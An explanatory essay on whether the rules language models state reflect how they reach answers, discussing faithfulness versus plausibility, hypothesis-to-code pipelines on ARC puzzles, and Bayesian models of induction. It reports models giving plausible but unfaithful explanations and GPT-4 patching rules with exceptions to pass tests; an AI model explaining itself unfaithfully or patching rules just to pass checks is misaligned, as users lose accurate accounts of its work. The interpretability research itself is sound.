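# Do the hypotheses a language model states reflect how it reaches its answer?

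## What the question asks, with a worked example

A language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Given a few inputs with their outputs, it can often supply the output for a new input. If asked which rule the examples follow, it will usually state one clearly. People who rely on these models would like to treat the stated rule as an account of how the model got its answer. Whether they should is a question for interpretability, the field that studies how machine-learning systems arrive at their outputs.

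Three lists of numbers each have an output. The list [2,5,9] gives 2, [1,8,4] gives 1, and [6,3,7] gives 6. What should [7,4,8] give?

This is an inductive task, in which the model sees input-output examples of an unstated rule and has to give the output for a new input. "Take the smallest item" fits the first two examples but fails the third, where the smallest item is 3 and the output is 6. "Take the first item" fits all three and gives 7 for [7,4,8]. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two rules to illustrate one account of human induction, in which people propose a rule, test it against the examples and revise it.

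The three examples fit more than one rule. "Take the first item if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest" fits them too, and it also turns [7,4,8] into 7. Suppose a model answers 7 and gives "take the first item" as its stated hypothesis, meaning the rule it says the examples follow. The answer and the rule are both right, but we still don't know whether the model got 7 by taking the first item, by following the more complicated rule, or by some process that nobody would describe as a rule.

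### Where the rule sits on the way to the answer

How a model's stated rule relates to its answer depends largely on which comes first and on what is still in the model's context when it produces the second. Three arrangements matter here.

In arrangement (a), the model answers from the examples and the new list, then states a rule based on the examples, the list and its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this predict-then-explain and writes it as drawing the answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then the explanation z from p(z | x, y). The examples affect the answer only through a direct route, meaning any path from the examples to the output that does not pass through the stated hypothesis. The stated rule may still accurately report how the model reached its answer, but it cannot have caused the answer because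 the model produced it afterwards.

In arrangement (b), the model states a rule and then answers with the examples still in view. The rule z comes from p(z | x), and the answer y comes from p(y | x, z). The examples x can affect the answer both through the stated rule and directly, since the second formula also conditions on x. Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, has the same structure.

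What happens inside arrangement (b) is an empirical matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguish four ways in which an instruction (examples included), a piece of written reasoning and an answer can hang together:

- In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone fixes the answer.
- With a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and no link joins those two.
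- Under full connection, the instruction and the reasoning both act on the answer.
- In isolation, neither of them does.

A language model can use all the preceding text when it produces the next word, so arrangement (b) allows full connection or any subset of those connections.

Bao and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, show that a model's reliance on its written working can vary greatly with the task. On long additions, replacing numbers in the working with random digits barely changed accuracy (78% to 76%), while adding a wrong suggested answer to the instruction cut it to 23%. On grade-school word problems, corrupting the working cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, and the wrong suggestion had no effect. The model and these percentages are long out of date, but the prompts had the same form in both tasks, and the answers depended heavily on the written working only in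 the word problems. We therefore can't conclude that a model used a rule just because it stated the rule before answering.

In arrangement (c), the model states a rule and a separate interpreter applies it to a new input. The interpreter can be a program, a parser or another language model. Qiu and colleagues write the output as I(h)(x), where the interpreter I turns the hypothesis h, the model's stated rule, into a function that acts on the new input x. The examples are not in that expression, so they can affect the output only through the rule. If the model writes "take the first item", the interpreter receives only those words and the list [7,4,8].

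The direct route from the examples to the answer is blocked only while the interpreter cannot see the examples. For their list tasks, Qiu and colleagues had a language model translate each rule into a Python program and then ran the program. A translator with access to the examples could fix a bad rule unnoticed, so the answer would no longer depend only on the stated rule.

The literature uses the label *explain-then-predict* inconsistently. In Sun's formula, the second step can still read the input, which makes it arrangement (b). *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, uses the label only for systems that predict from the explanation alone, which is arrangement (c), and puts chain of thought in a different category. To find out whether a direct route remains, one has to check what the second step can read.

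### Faithful, and what it is easily taken for

A stated hypothesis is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output, whether or not the hypothesis is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to keep this notion distinct. They criticized researchers for confusing it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst possible case in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

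The list task shows how a stated rule can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the new list is [6,3,8], and a model finds the most similar example, [6,3,7], and copies its output, 6. Asked for the rule, the model states "take the first item". That rule is correct, and anyone who checks it against the examples will find it convincing. It is also output-consistent, which means that applying the rule correctly gives the model's output. But it is unfaithful, because the model never took the first item of the new list. Changing the new list to [4,3,7] would reveal the copying, because the nearest example would still yield 6, while the stated rule would give 4.

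A model might pick the smallest number, answer 4 for [7,4,8], and state the rule "take the smallest item". Its answer and rule would both be wrong, but its account would be faithful because it describes how the model reached the answer. The copying model's account would also be faithful if it stated that it gave the output of the most similar example, though few readers would accept that as the rule behind the three lists.

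Of these properties, output-consistency is the easiest to mistake for faithfulness, because anyone can check it. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar property called fidelity, which is measured by treating the explanation as a small model and scoring how often it reproduces the original model's decisions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this kind of agreement a training target. For scientific hypotheses, they propose rewarding a model when the rule it states maps a set of inputs to the matching outputs.

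Checking many inputs is far better than checking one. A single list such as [4,3,7] was enough to expose the copying model. But this check only compares outputs. A program that scans a list for its smallest item and a program that sorts the list and returns the first item agree on every list, even though they find the answer in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They don't endorse this assumption, and the two programs are a counterexample to it.

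The consistency check can also fail a faithful sentence, because a model may try to follow its stated rule and make a mistake. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about models that fill in a checklist or rubric before reaching a decision. A mismatch between rubric and decision may show only that the rubric was hard to add up. Output-consistency is therefore weaker than faithfulness, and such mistakes also make it a noisy sign of faithfulness.

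An output relies causally on a stated hypothesis when changing the hypothesis changes the output accordingly. For example, if we replace "take the first item" with "take the last item" and leave everything else alone, the output for [7,4,8] should change from 7 to 8. Agreement between the hypothesis and the output doesn't establish causal reliance because, as Somov and colleagues point out, a model can reach a decision by a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with what it wrote down.

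Reliance is also different from faithfulness. A model in arrangement (a) might take the first item and then report that it did. Its sentence would be faithful, even though editing the sentence would not change the output. A model can also rely on a sentence that omits part of its process. For example, it might apply its stated rule and then discard any result above nine. On [7,4,8], the output would follow every edit to the rule, but the sentence would not mention the final check. Researchers disagree about whether such an omission makes a sentence unfaithful.

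### Faithful to what?

Arrangement (c) appears to guarantee faithfulness. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) claim this guarantee for a two-stage system. First, a language model translates a question into a chain that mixes plain-language comments with program code. Then a solver that contains no language model runs the code and returns the result. Because the answer is whatever the code computes, the code must be a true account of how the answer was produced, whether the answer is right or wrong.

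This is system-level faithfulness, which means accuracy about how the whole pipeline gets its output. Model-level faithfulness is accuracy about what happens inside the language model. Lyu and colleagues claim much less about that, and describe the translation stage as "still opaque". In the list task, a pipeline might state "take the first item", run a one-line program and return 7. That statement accurately describes how the pipeline got 7, but not how the model came to write the statement. The model may have tested several rules against the examples, or it may have produced the phrase that most often accompanies short lists of numbers. In Lyu and colleagues' system, the translating model also reads the question, so the design allows it to work out an answer internally and then write code that returns it.

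A smaller gap also matters for hypotheses stated in words. The solver runs the code and ignores the comments, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code. A comment reading "take the first item" could sit above code that returns the smallest, and the pipeline would output 4 for [7,4,8]. The guarantee covers the code, and it extends to the English comment only if the two match.

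### Why every test is indirect

To determine whether a sentence is faithful at the model level, researchers would compare it with the model's actual reasoning, but they usually don't know what that reasoning is. With access to the model, they can record every number it computes, but they have no agreed way to translate those numbers into statements such as "this model takes the first item".

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Correct answers don't help either, because they show what the model should have done rather than what it did. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users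 would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system decides.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. GPT-4's results on list problems in Qiu and colleagues' study are a typical example. When the 2023 version answered directly, it got 65% of individual new lists right, but it got every list right in only 40% of tasks. When it instead proposed and revised rules for a program to run, the figures were 71% and 61%. A system that has found the rule and applies it reliably should get all the lists in a task right, so Qiu and colleagues reasonably suspect that some of the correct direct answers did not come from the expected computation. But a model that knew the rule and occasionally misapplied it would produce the same gap between the two scores.

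Each kind of test makes its own assumptions, and the tests can disagree. Sun reports that training models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve their scores on others. Either some of the measures are poor or, as Sun thinks more likely, they measure different things under the same name.

The answer is also a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and propose assessing degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or region of inputs. For example, "take the first item" might describe a model well on lists of three digits and badly on lists of forty. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a later study of causal structure in language models, similarly concludes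 that a model most likely mixes reasoning from its text with explaining a conclusion it already holds.

### Four views and what divides them

On the first view, running a stated rule as code means that the rule produces the answer, so a hypothesis-then-program pipeline guarantees that the stated hypothesis reflects how the answer was reached. On the second, a model assigns probability to many rules and its answer may draw on all of them (a posterior predictive, in statistics), so any one stated rule is a single sample from that distribution. On the third, stated rules are not guaranteed to reflect how a model reached its answer, but in practice they are good evidence of it. On the fourth, the rule and the answer come from separate processes, which may agree without either depending on the other.

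These views differ on four questions. Does changing the stated hypothesis change the answer? Can a model state a rule that researchers already know it uses? Does anything in the model's internal activity correspond to a rule? And is a hypothesis unfaithful if it leaves something out? Experiments provide direct evidence on the first three questions, but the fourth depends partly on how strictly one defines "faithful".

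## The view that running a hypothesis as code makes it the real route to the answer

In the hypothesis-then-program pipeline, a model states rules in language, turns them into code, tests the code on the examples and runs it on the new input. The attraction is that the program shows where the answer came from. For example, a program that takes the first item of a list returns 7 for [7,4,8] because 7 is the first item. A reader can inspect the program, predict what it will return for a new list, and run it on the original examples to check whether it reproduces them. If the rule is wrong, editing it changes the answer.

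People who hold this view can also reply to the worry that the model may have come up with its rule in some peculiar way. Whether a physicist's prediction follows from her theory doesn't depend on how she thought of the theory. In the same way, they can argue, the program fully explains why the answer is 7, and how the model came up with the program is a separate question.

This argument holds only for the last step of the pipeline, in which running the program produces the output. It doesn't cover the two earlier steps, from the examples to a hypothesis stated in a sentence, and from that sentence to a program.

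### A bottleneck made of words

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) asked whether a system learns better from a few examples if it has to put what it has learned into a sentence. Their system has two neural networks. A proposal model generates candidate descriptions from the examples, and an interpretation model f takes a description w and a new input x and returns an output, f(x; w).

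To learn a new task, the system draws a fixed number of descriptions from the proposal model (10 for image tasks, 100 for text tasks). It measures the interpretation model's error on the examples under each description and keeps the description with the lowest error. It then answers new cases with f(x; w), so the examples can affect its answers only through that description. Andreas and colleagues call this a "linguistic bottleneck".

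The bottleneck improved accuracy. In one test the system saw five words that some rule had altered, and had to alter a sixth in the same way. It got 76% of these right, while the best comparison system without the bottleneck got 62%. On image classification the figures were 70% and 64%.

On the image tasks, the system often classified correctly although its descriptions rarely matched the true concept. Sometimes part of a description was enough. If it mentioned a circle, for example, the interpretation model could rule out the wrong images whatever the rest of the sentence was. On the word tasks, the system did better with its own descriptions (80% on the validation set) than with human ones (75%), partly because some human annotators had written things like "I have no idea".

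These results point to a gap in the view, though Andreas and colleagues do not put it this way. An answer can depend on a stated hypothesis even if the hypothesis is a poor account of how the system reached it. Their interpreter is a trained network, so the network determines what effect a sentence has. If it responds only to the word "circle", the output still depends on the sentence, but a person who reads the sentence in the ordinary way will misunderstand what the system does.

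A formal language with an execution engine helps because its expressions have a fixed meaning. Andreas and colleagues also tried this, using regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. Accuracy was 76% when the trained network interpreted the expressions and 90% when an execution engine ran them.

### From 64 sentences to one program

In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), Wang, Zelikman and colleagues replaced the trained interpreter with Python and had GPT-4 write both the sentences and the code. Their hardest test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid and apply it to a new input. Wang and colleagues drew 100 puzzles at random from the 400 in the public training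 set.

For each puzzle, the automatic version of the pipeline runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the example pairs and writes 64 hypotheses in English. Its prompt includes two other puzzles with rules that humans wrote, and a list of ideas that might be relevant, such as symmetry, counting and containment.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 hypotheses into 8.
3. For each of the 8, GPT-4 writes 8 Python programs, which makes 64 programs.
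4. A computer runs the programs on the example pairs. If a program reproduces every example output, the pipeline runs it on the new grid and returns the result.
5. If no program passes, GPT-4 receives an example that a program got wrong, along with the error message or the incorrect output, and revises the program. This can happen up to three times. If there is still no program that passes, the pipeline uses the one that gets the most examples right.

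Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods and with two versions that used human help.

| What GPT-4 worked from | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The examples, answering directly | 17 |
| The examples, writing 64 programs with no hypothesis | 23 |
| 8 hypotheses condensed from its own 64 | 30 |
| One of its own hypotheses, which a human had picked as correct | 33 |
| A hypothesis that a human had written | 45 |

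These scores are from 2023, and newer models have far surpassed the one tested. A hand-built search program from 2020, with no language model, solved 43 of the same 100 puzzles. The differences between the rows still matter.

Using code raised the number of puzzles solved from 17 to 23. Adding stated hypotheses raised it to 30, with GPT-4 writing 64 programs in both cases, but much of that second gain may have come from repair rounds. Without repair, GPT-4 solved only 24 puzzles using the condensed hypotheses, and Wang and colleagues mention no repair rounds in their description of the method that used programs alone. If that method had none, the fair comparison is 23 against 24, and GPT-4's own condensed hypotheses added almost nothing on ARC.

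Programs that GPT-4 wrote from human-written hypotheses solved 38 puzzles without repair, so a good hypothesis clearly did change what GPT-4 programmed. GPT-4's own hypotheses also changed its programs on some easier tasks. On 100 tasks from List Functions, a set of problems in which a rule turns one list of numbers into another, direct answers scored 31%, programs written without hypotheses 59%, and programs written from hypotheses 69%. On 89 text-editing tasks, however, programs scored 94.3% with or without hypotheses.

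A correct hypothesis did not guarantee a correct program either. For 49 of the ARC puzzles, human judges found a correct hypothesis among GPT-4's 64, and the pipeline produced a working program for 33 of those 49. In one puzzle, a human-written description mentioned a "color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns and wrote the wrong program. It wrote a correct program from its own hypothesis, which mentioned a 3x3 colored square.

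### Scoring and revising rules

Qiu and colleagues arranged the steps differently. Their loop tests and revises the hypothesis itself, where Wang and colleagues revise the program. In each round the model proposes N hypotheses. An interpreter I applies each hypothesis h to the examples D, and the score of h is the share of examples on which the interpreter gives the right output:

s(h, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[I(h)(x) = y]

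The sum runs over the example pairs (x, y) in D, |D| is the number of pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 if the interpreter's output matches y and 0 if it doesn't. The loop keeps the hypothesis with the highest score. If that hypothesis fails on some examples, the model receives those examples, with the expected and actual outputs, and proposes N new hypotheses. The loop stops when a hypothesis gets every example right or after T rounds. Qiu and colleagues used at most three rounds and five hypotheses per round.

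In the opening list task, "take the smallest item" scores 2/3 because it fails on [6,3,7]. The loop would then show the model [6,3,7] with the expected output 6 and the actual output 3, and the model might propose "take the first item", which scores 1. "Take the first item if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest" also scores 1, so the loop's result depends on which of the two rules the model proposes.

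The loop's biggest success was on MiniSCAN, a task with invented words. The model sees 14 examples and has to work out a small grammar that turns phrases into sequences of colors. One rule might be that "siun" becomes BLUE, and another that any phrase followed by "mcneilt" appears three times, so "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 62% of new phrases right but never got every phrase in a task right. It got every phrase right in 46% of tasks with a single hypothesis and no revision, and in 95% with three rounds and one hypothesis per round.

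Using five hypotheses per round did slightly worse, at 85%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the extra choice favored grammars that fitted the examples well but generalized badly. On List Functions, the extra rounds and hypotheses helped. The full loop completely solved 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for a single unrevised hypothesis.

But on MiniARC, a version of ARC with 5x5 grids, direct answers got 33% of individual grids right and the loop got only 19%, although the two methods completely solved about the same share of tasks (14% and 15%). GPT-4 could evidently produce many correct grids without being able to produce a working rule for them.

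MiniSCAN is also the clearest case for the view that running a rule makes it the route to the answer. The model has to write its rules in a fixed grammar notation, and a conventional parser applies them, with no language model between the stated rule and the output. The grammar GPT-4 stated is therefore how the system got BLUE BLUE BLUE. For List Functions and MiniARC, the rules are in English, so a language model has to translate them into Python before they can be run.

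### When the code writer has the examples

The problem with this argument is the step from sentence to program. A sentence determines a program only if the program's author has no other information about the task, and in Wang and colleagues' pipeline GPT-4 has much more. The prompt for writing code begins with all the example pairs, then asks for a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. The hypothesis comes near the end, with the words "Hint: You may want to use the following guidance to implement the function".

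A programmer who ignored the hint and worked out the rule from the examples would still be doing what the prompt asks. The output would still follow from the code, but the code might be based only on the examples, not the English hypothesis.

Wang and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that the code writer works from the examples without using the stated hypothesis. They wanted to solve more puzzles, and giving the code writer the examples makes sense for that purpose. The possibility is an inference from their design, and several of their results make it plausible.

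GPT-4 solved 23 puzzles by writing programs from the examples without a hypothesis. If most of those are among the 30 it solved with condensed hypotheses, it didn't need the hypothesis for most of its successes.

Wang and colleagues print one puzzle in full. The input is an 8x8 black grid with one small colored shape in it, and the output is two copies of the shape side by side. The condensed hypothesis given to GPT-4 was to extract the shape and "expand or duplicate" it "according to the specified pattern". But the hypothesis doesn't specify a pattern, so it leaves open how many copies there should be and whether they go next to each other or on top of each other. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program, and the missing details were in the examples.

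The pipeline solved 30 puzzles using the condensed hypotheses. For 28 of them, human judges had found a correct hypothesis among the original 64, but they had found none for the other two. The condensing step may have combined several wrong hypotheses into a right one, the judges may have missed a correct one, or GPT-4 may have inferred the rule from the examples while writing the code. Two puzzles are too few to support a strong conclusion.

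Hiding the examples from the code writer at the start would not stop them from influencing the program independently of the hypothesis. The repair prompt contains an example that the program got wrong, with the correct output. Even without repair, the pipeline writes eight programs for each hypothesis and keeps one that passes the tests. If the hypothesis leaves a choice open, the eight programs may try several of the options. The tests will then select the option that fits the examples, so the hypothesis gets credit for a detail that the tests supplied.

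None of this shows that the code writer usually ignores the hypothesis. Human-written hypotheses nearly doubled the score of programs alone, and GPT-4 made an error by following the phrase about a color pattern, even though the examples were in its prompt. But for any single solved puzzle, an outsider can't tell whether the hypothesis led to the solution.

Qiu and colleagues avoid most of this. Their translation prompt contains the rule and a short description of the data format, but no examples. They point out that the rule therefore has to contain enough information for the interpreter to apply it. A phrase like "according to the specified pattern" would not be enough, because the translator has no examples that show the pattern. The examples still determine which hypothesis is selected, but the output then depends on that hypothesis as stated.

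The translator can still depart from the sentence, either by misreading it or by filling in a vague phrase with a guess that happens to be right. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of mistranslation. They looked through the programs and found that the model could often represent the English faithfully, but they don't give a count, so the failure rate is unknown.

If the model states its hypothesis in Python, no translator is needed. The stated rule is then the program that runs, so the two cannot differ. When Qiu and colleagues tried this, the share of completely solved tasks rose from 61% to 66% on List Functions and fell from 15% to 14% on MiniARC. Anyone who wants this guarantee should probably ask for the rule in Python and accept that readers will need to know some of the language.

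### What the program doesn't tell us about the model

Even when a model states its rule as code and the code passes the tests, how the model arrived at the rule stays hidden, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' system.

In Qiu and colleagues' notation, a hypothesis is a draw from P(h | d, examples), where d is the feedback from earlier rounds. This describes the model's input and output, but not how the model gets from one to the other. For instance, the model might have seen the puzzle before. Wang and colleagues consider this possible because both ARC and the human-written hypotheses were public when OpenAI trained GPT-4. They found some evidence against it, since GPT-4 could not reproduce the remaining examples when given part of a puzzle. But the pipeline would have written and run the same program if GPT-4 had simply remembered a rule.

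The final rule doesn't show how the model revised it. Qiu and colleagues noticed that when a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to add an exception rather than start afresh. In one task it first proposed removing the value 2 from the list. After seeing the failures, it proposed removing the value 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise removing the value 2. The second rule accurately describes what the program does, but probably not what GPT-4 took the pattern to be, since it reads like a patch to get past the test.

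Wang and colleagues selected the winning hypothesis by testing the candidates, without using the model's own confidence. They sampled 64 hypotheses per puzzle because GPT-4 could not reliably find a good one on the first try, and even then about half the puzzles had no correct hypothesis. If someone had simply asked GPT-4 for the rule, it might well have given one of the other 63.

Wang and colleagues also tried to do without so many tests by having an older model, GPT-3, rank GPT-4's hypotheses according to how probable they made the examples. In 21 puzzles with a correct hypothesis among the 64, the ranking put it in the top 16 only 10 times. This is indirect evidence about GPT-4, since a different model did the ranking. It does suggest that the rule a model finds most convincing and the rule that survives testing can easily be different rules. (In the Bayesian terms that Wang and colleagues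 use, the model supplies the candidates and the tests reweight them.)

A defender can reply that the claim was only about what produced the output, and the program produced it. That is right, and for many purposes it is enough. Someone who uses such a pipeline to clean up a spreadsheet, for example, needs to know what the program does to the cells, and can read the program to find out. But the view then establishes only that the hypothesis reflects how the system as a whole reaches its answer, not how the model itself works.

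### ARC in 2026

In 2023 it was reasonable to judge a hypothesis by whether its program reproduced the examples. Wang and colleagues found that, with a single exception, programs that reproduced all the examples also got the new grid right. Fitting the examples is a much less reliable sign of a correct answer on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles that followed in 2025. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a solver that contains no language model and evolves programs by trial and selection. With a larger search budget on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, the solver found more programs that fitted the examples but solved no more puzzles.

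The new grid often contains something that the examples do not. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle in which water flows downward in all the examples, but the new grid also has walls that block the flow. A rule that ignores walls and a rule that handles them fit the examples equally well. Running both as programs produces two different grids, and there is no test to choose between them.

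Land's own solver deals with this by not using tests to choose the final answer. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from several commercial models. Eight come from models that work from a text version of the puzzle, ten from models that work from a picture of it, and eleven from models that write code. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and their reasoning and vote for the two best grids, since the rules allow two attempts. In February 2026 this solver led the official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 72.9%, and it scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Both scores are far above the 30% in the 2023 experiments, though the puzzles and the number of attempts differ.

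On the 130 test grids for which all 29 candidates were available, the code writers solved 18 that the text-based candidates missed. But they missed 7 that the text-based candidates solved and 11 that the picture-based candidates solved. None of the eleven code writers solved one puzzle that involves magnifying a small region, while seven of the ten picture-based candidates did.

When a text-based or picture-based candidate wins the vote, a model wrote out the grid rather than computing it with a program. The model also wrote an explanation, and the judges chose the candidate partly because they found that explanation convincing. The judges can also write a new grid. In one puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong, and the judges pieced together the right answer from parts of several. So the solver's output only sometimes comes from running a stated rule.

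Other systems stay closer to the 2023 recipe. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the organization that runs the benchmark, calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the year. The term there covers any procedure that proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. Two of the systems in the report search for explicit rules. Eric Pang's evolves Python programs, and Jeremy Berman's evolves instructions in ordinary English.

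*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that the system that evolves English instructions scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Pang's code-based system scored 77.1% and 26.0%. English instructions did at least as well as code, which is awkward for this view because a computer can't run English. A language model presumably has to carry out the instructions, and Qiu and colleagues found in 2023 that models often misapply their own rules.

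Land reports that repeatedly refining his candidates made them more alike and lowered the score, which fits GPT-4's tendency to patch rules it should have dropped.

Several strong systems state no rule. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, adjusts a neural network's weights for each puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly improving a draft of the answer grid. Chollet and colleagues describe such networks as programs too, with the weights as the program text, but nobody can read a rule from those weights as they could from a line of Python.

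The commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 without any pipeline around it. Land mentions that the official test uses OpenAI's models in a mode that disables external tools, which suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro ran no code. The secondary source IntuitionLabs lists later scores of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and more than 95% for two systems built around other models. The models also cost less on their own. A refinement system by the company Poetiq reached 54% at about $31 per puzzle, and a cheaper setting of GPT-5.2 soon came within about a point of that for $1.90.

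One could argue that these models still follow the pipeline, but within their own reasoning. Chollet and colleagues suggest reading a chain of thought as a program in natural language, and quote passages in which models find that a proposed solution fails and go back to try another. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000 tokens (word fragments) of such reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, goes further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

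Leading models still state rules, and some state rules that look a lot like code, but they no longer need a separate interpreter. The interpreter guaranteed that the answer came from the stated rule. When the same model does every step with the examples still in view, it can go directly from the examples to the answer without using the rule, however formal the rule looks. Calling the reasoning a program doesn't change this, because no machine has to execute it.

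In 2023, running a hypothesis as code raised the score considerably and left a record of how the system got the answer. The best models now gain little or no accuracy from it, but it still costs more, so the record is the main reason to choose a pipeline today. Most users see answers from models working without such a pipeline, and the argument from execution doesn't apply to those answers.

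## The view that a stated hypothesis is one sample from many

A model that answers without a pipeline doesn't have to settle on one rule. It can assign some probability to several rules, all of which affect its answer. The rule it states when asked may be one of these and still leave out much of what went into the answer.

Psychologists developed this idea to explain how people learn from a few examples. They formulated it mathematically, so we can calculate how much a single stated rule leaves out.

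### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to play a guessing game. A computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts, then rates how likely it is to accept each of 30 other numbers.

After seeing only 16, players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87, so both arithmetic and closeness to 16 affected their ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple arithmetic rule, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples.

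It is not obvious why players were so sure about the powers of two. "Even numbers" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 as well, and so does "powers of two except 32". Tenenbaum's explanation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing examples X:

p(h | X) ∝ p(h) · p(X | h)

The prior, p(h), is how probable the hypothesis was before we saw any examples. The likelihood, p(X | h), is how probable these examples would be if the hypothesis were true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we still have to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled value, p(h | X), is the posterior.

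Suppose the program draws its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If a hypothesis h contains |h| numbers, it gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|. The likelihood of n examples is then

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h contains all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't.

Under the resulting size principle, the smaller of two sets that fit the examples has the higher likelihood, and its advantage multiplies with every new example. A program that accepts all 50 even numbers is unlikely to show four powers of two in a row by chance. The principle also applies outside arithmetic. In an earlier example, Tenenbaum considered a learner who must infer the healthy range of cholesterol and insulin from the levels of some healthy people. As the learner sees more of them, the narrowest range that includes them all quickly becomes more probable.

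To predict whether the program will accept a new number y, Tenenbaum's learner doesn't pick a hypothesis. It adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain y:

p(y ∈ C | X) = Σ 1[y ∈ h] · p(h | X)

Here C is the set of numbers the program accepts. The sum, which is the posterior predictive, runs over all hypotheses h, and the bracketed term is 1 if h contains y and 0 otherwise.

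### Two hypotheses and the number 24

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "powers of two" and "even numbers", and the learner starts with no preference. There are 7 powers of two from 1 to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. After the learner sees 16, the likelihoods are 1/7 and 1/50, so the odds are 50 to 7 in favor of "powers of two", or about 7 to 1.

Will the program accept 24? Only "even numbers" contains 24, so the answer is the posterior probability of "even numbers":

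(1/50) / (1/7 + 1/50) ≈ 12%

Each further power of two multiplies the odds by another 50/7.

| Examples seen | Odds for "powers of two" | Probability that the program accepts 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 to 1 | 12% |
| 16, 8 | 51 to 1 | 1.9% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 364 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | about 2,600 to 1 | 0.04% |

When asked for the rule after seeing only 16, this learner can reasonably answer "powers of two", since it gives that rule a probability of 88%. If it used only that rule, it would give 24 a probability of zero, because 24 is not a power of two. It instead gives 24 a probability of 12%, which comes entirely from "even numbers", a rule it didn't mention.

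Stating "even numbers" instead would be less accurate, because that rule gives 24 a probability of 100%. Neither rule alone yields 12%. A true account would have to include both rules and how strongly the learner believes each.

The omission is easy to miss if one checks only 32. Both rules accept that number, so the learner is certain about it, and "powers of two" looks like a complete explanation of the answer. After four examples, the omission hardly matters for any number. How much a single stated rule leaves out depends on how widely the learner's belief is spread across rules, which we can't judge from how confident the statement sounds.

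Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of arithmetic properties and intervals such as "numbers between 16 and 23". Its predictions explained 91% of the variation in the players' average ratings (R² = 0.91). A version that used only the smallest set that fit the examples, with no averaging, explained 47%. It did well after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, where one hypothesis dominates, and badly after 16 alone. So the average player does not behave like a learner who always uses the smallest set that fits. But each player could still have applied a single rule, with different players applying different rules.

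### One person, one rule?

Players who had seen only 16 rated the chance that the program accepts 64 at around 50% on average. Eight undecided people would produce that average, but so would four people who were sure the program accepts 64 and four who were sure it doesn't. The average therefore doesn't show whether a player who stated one rule would be leaving out others they were considering.

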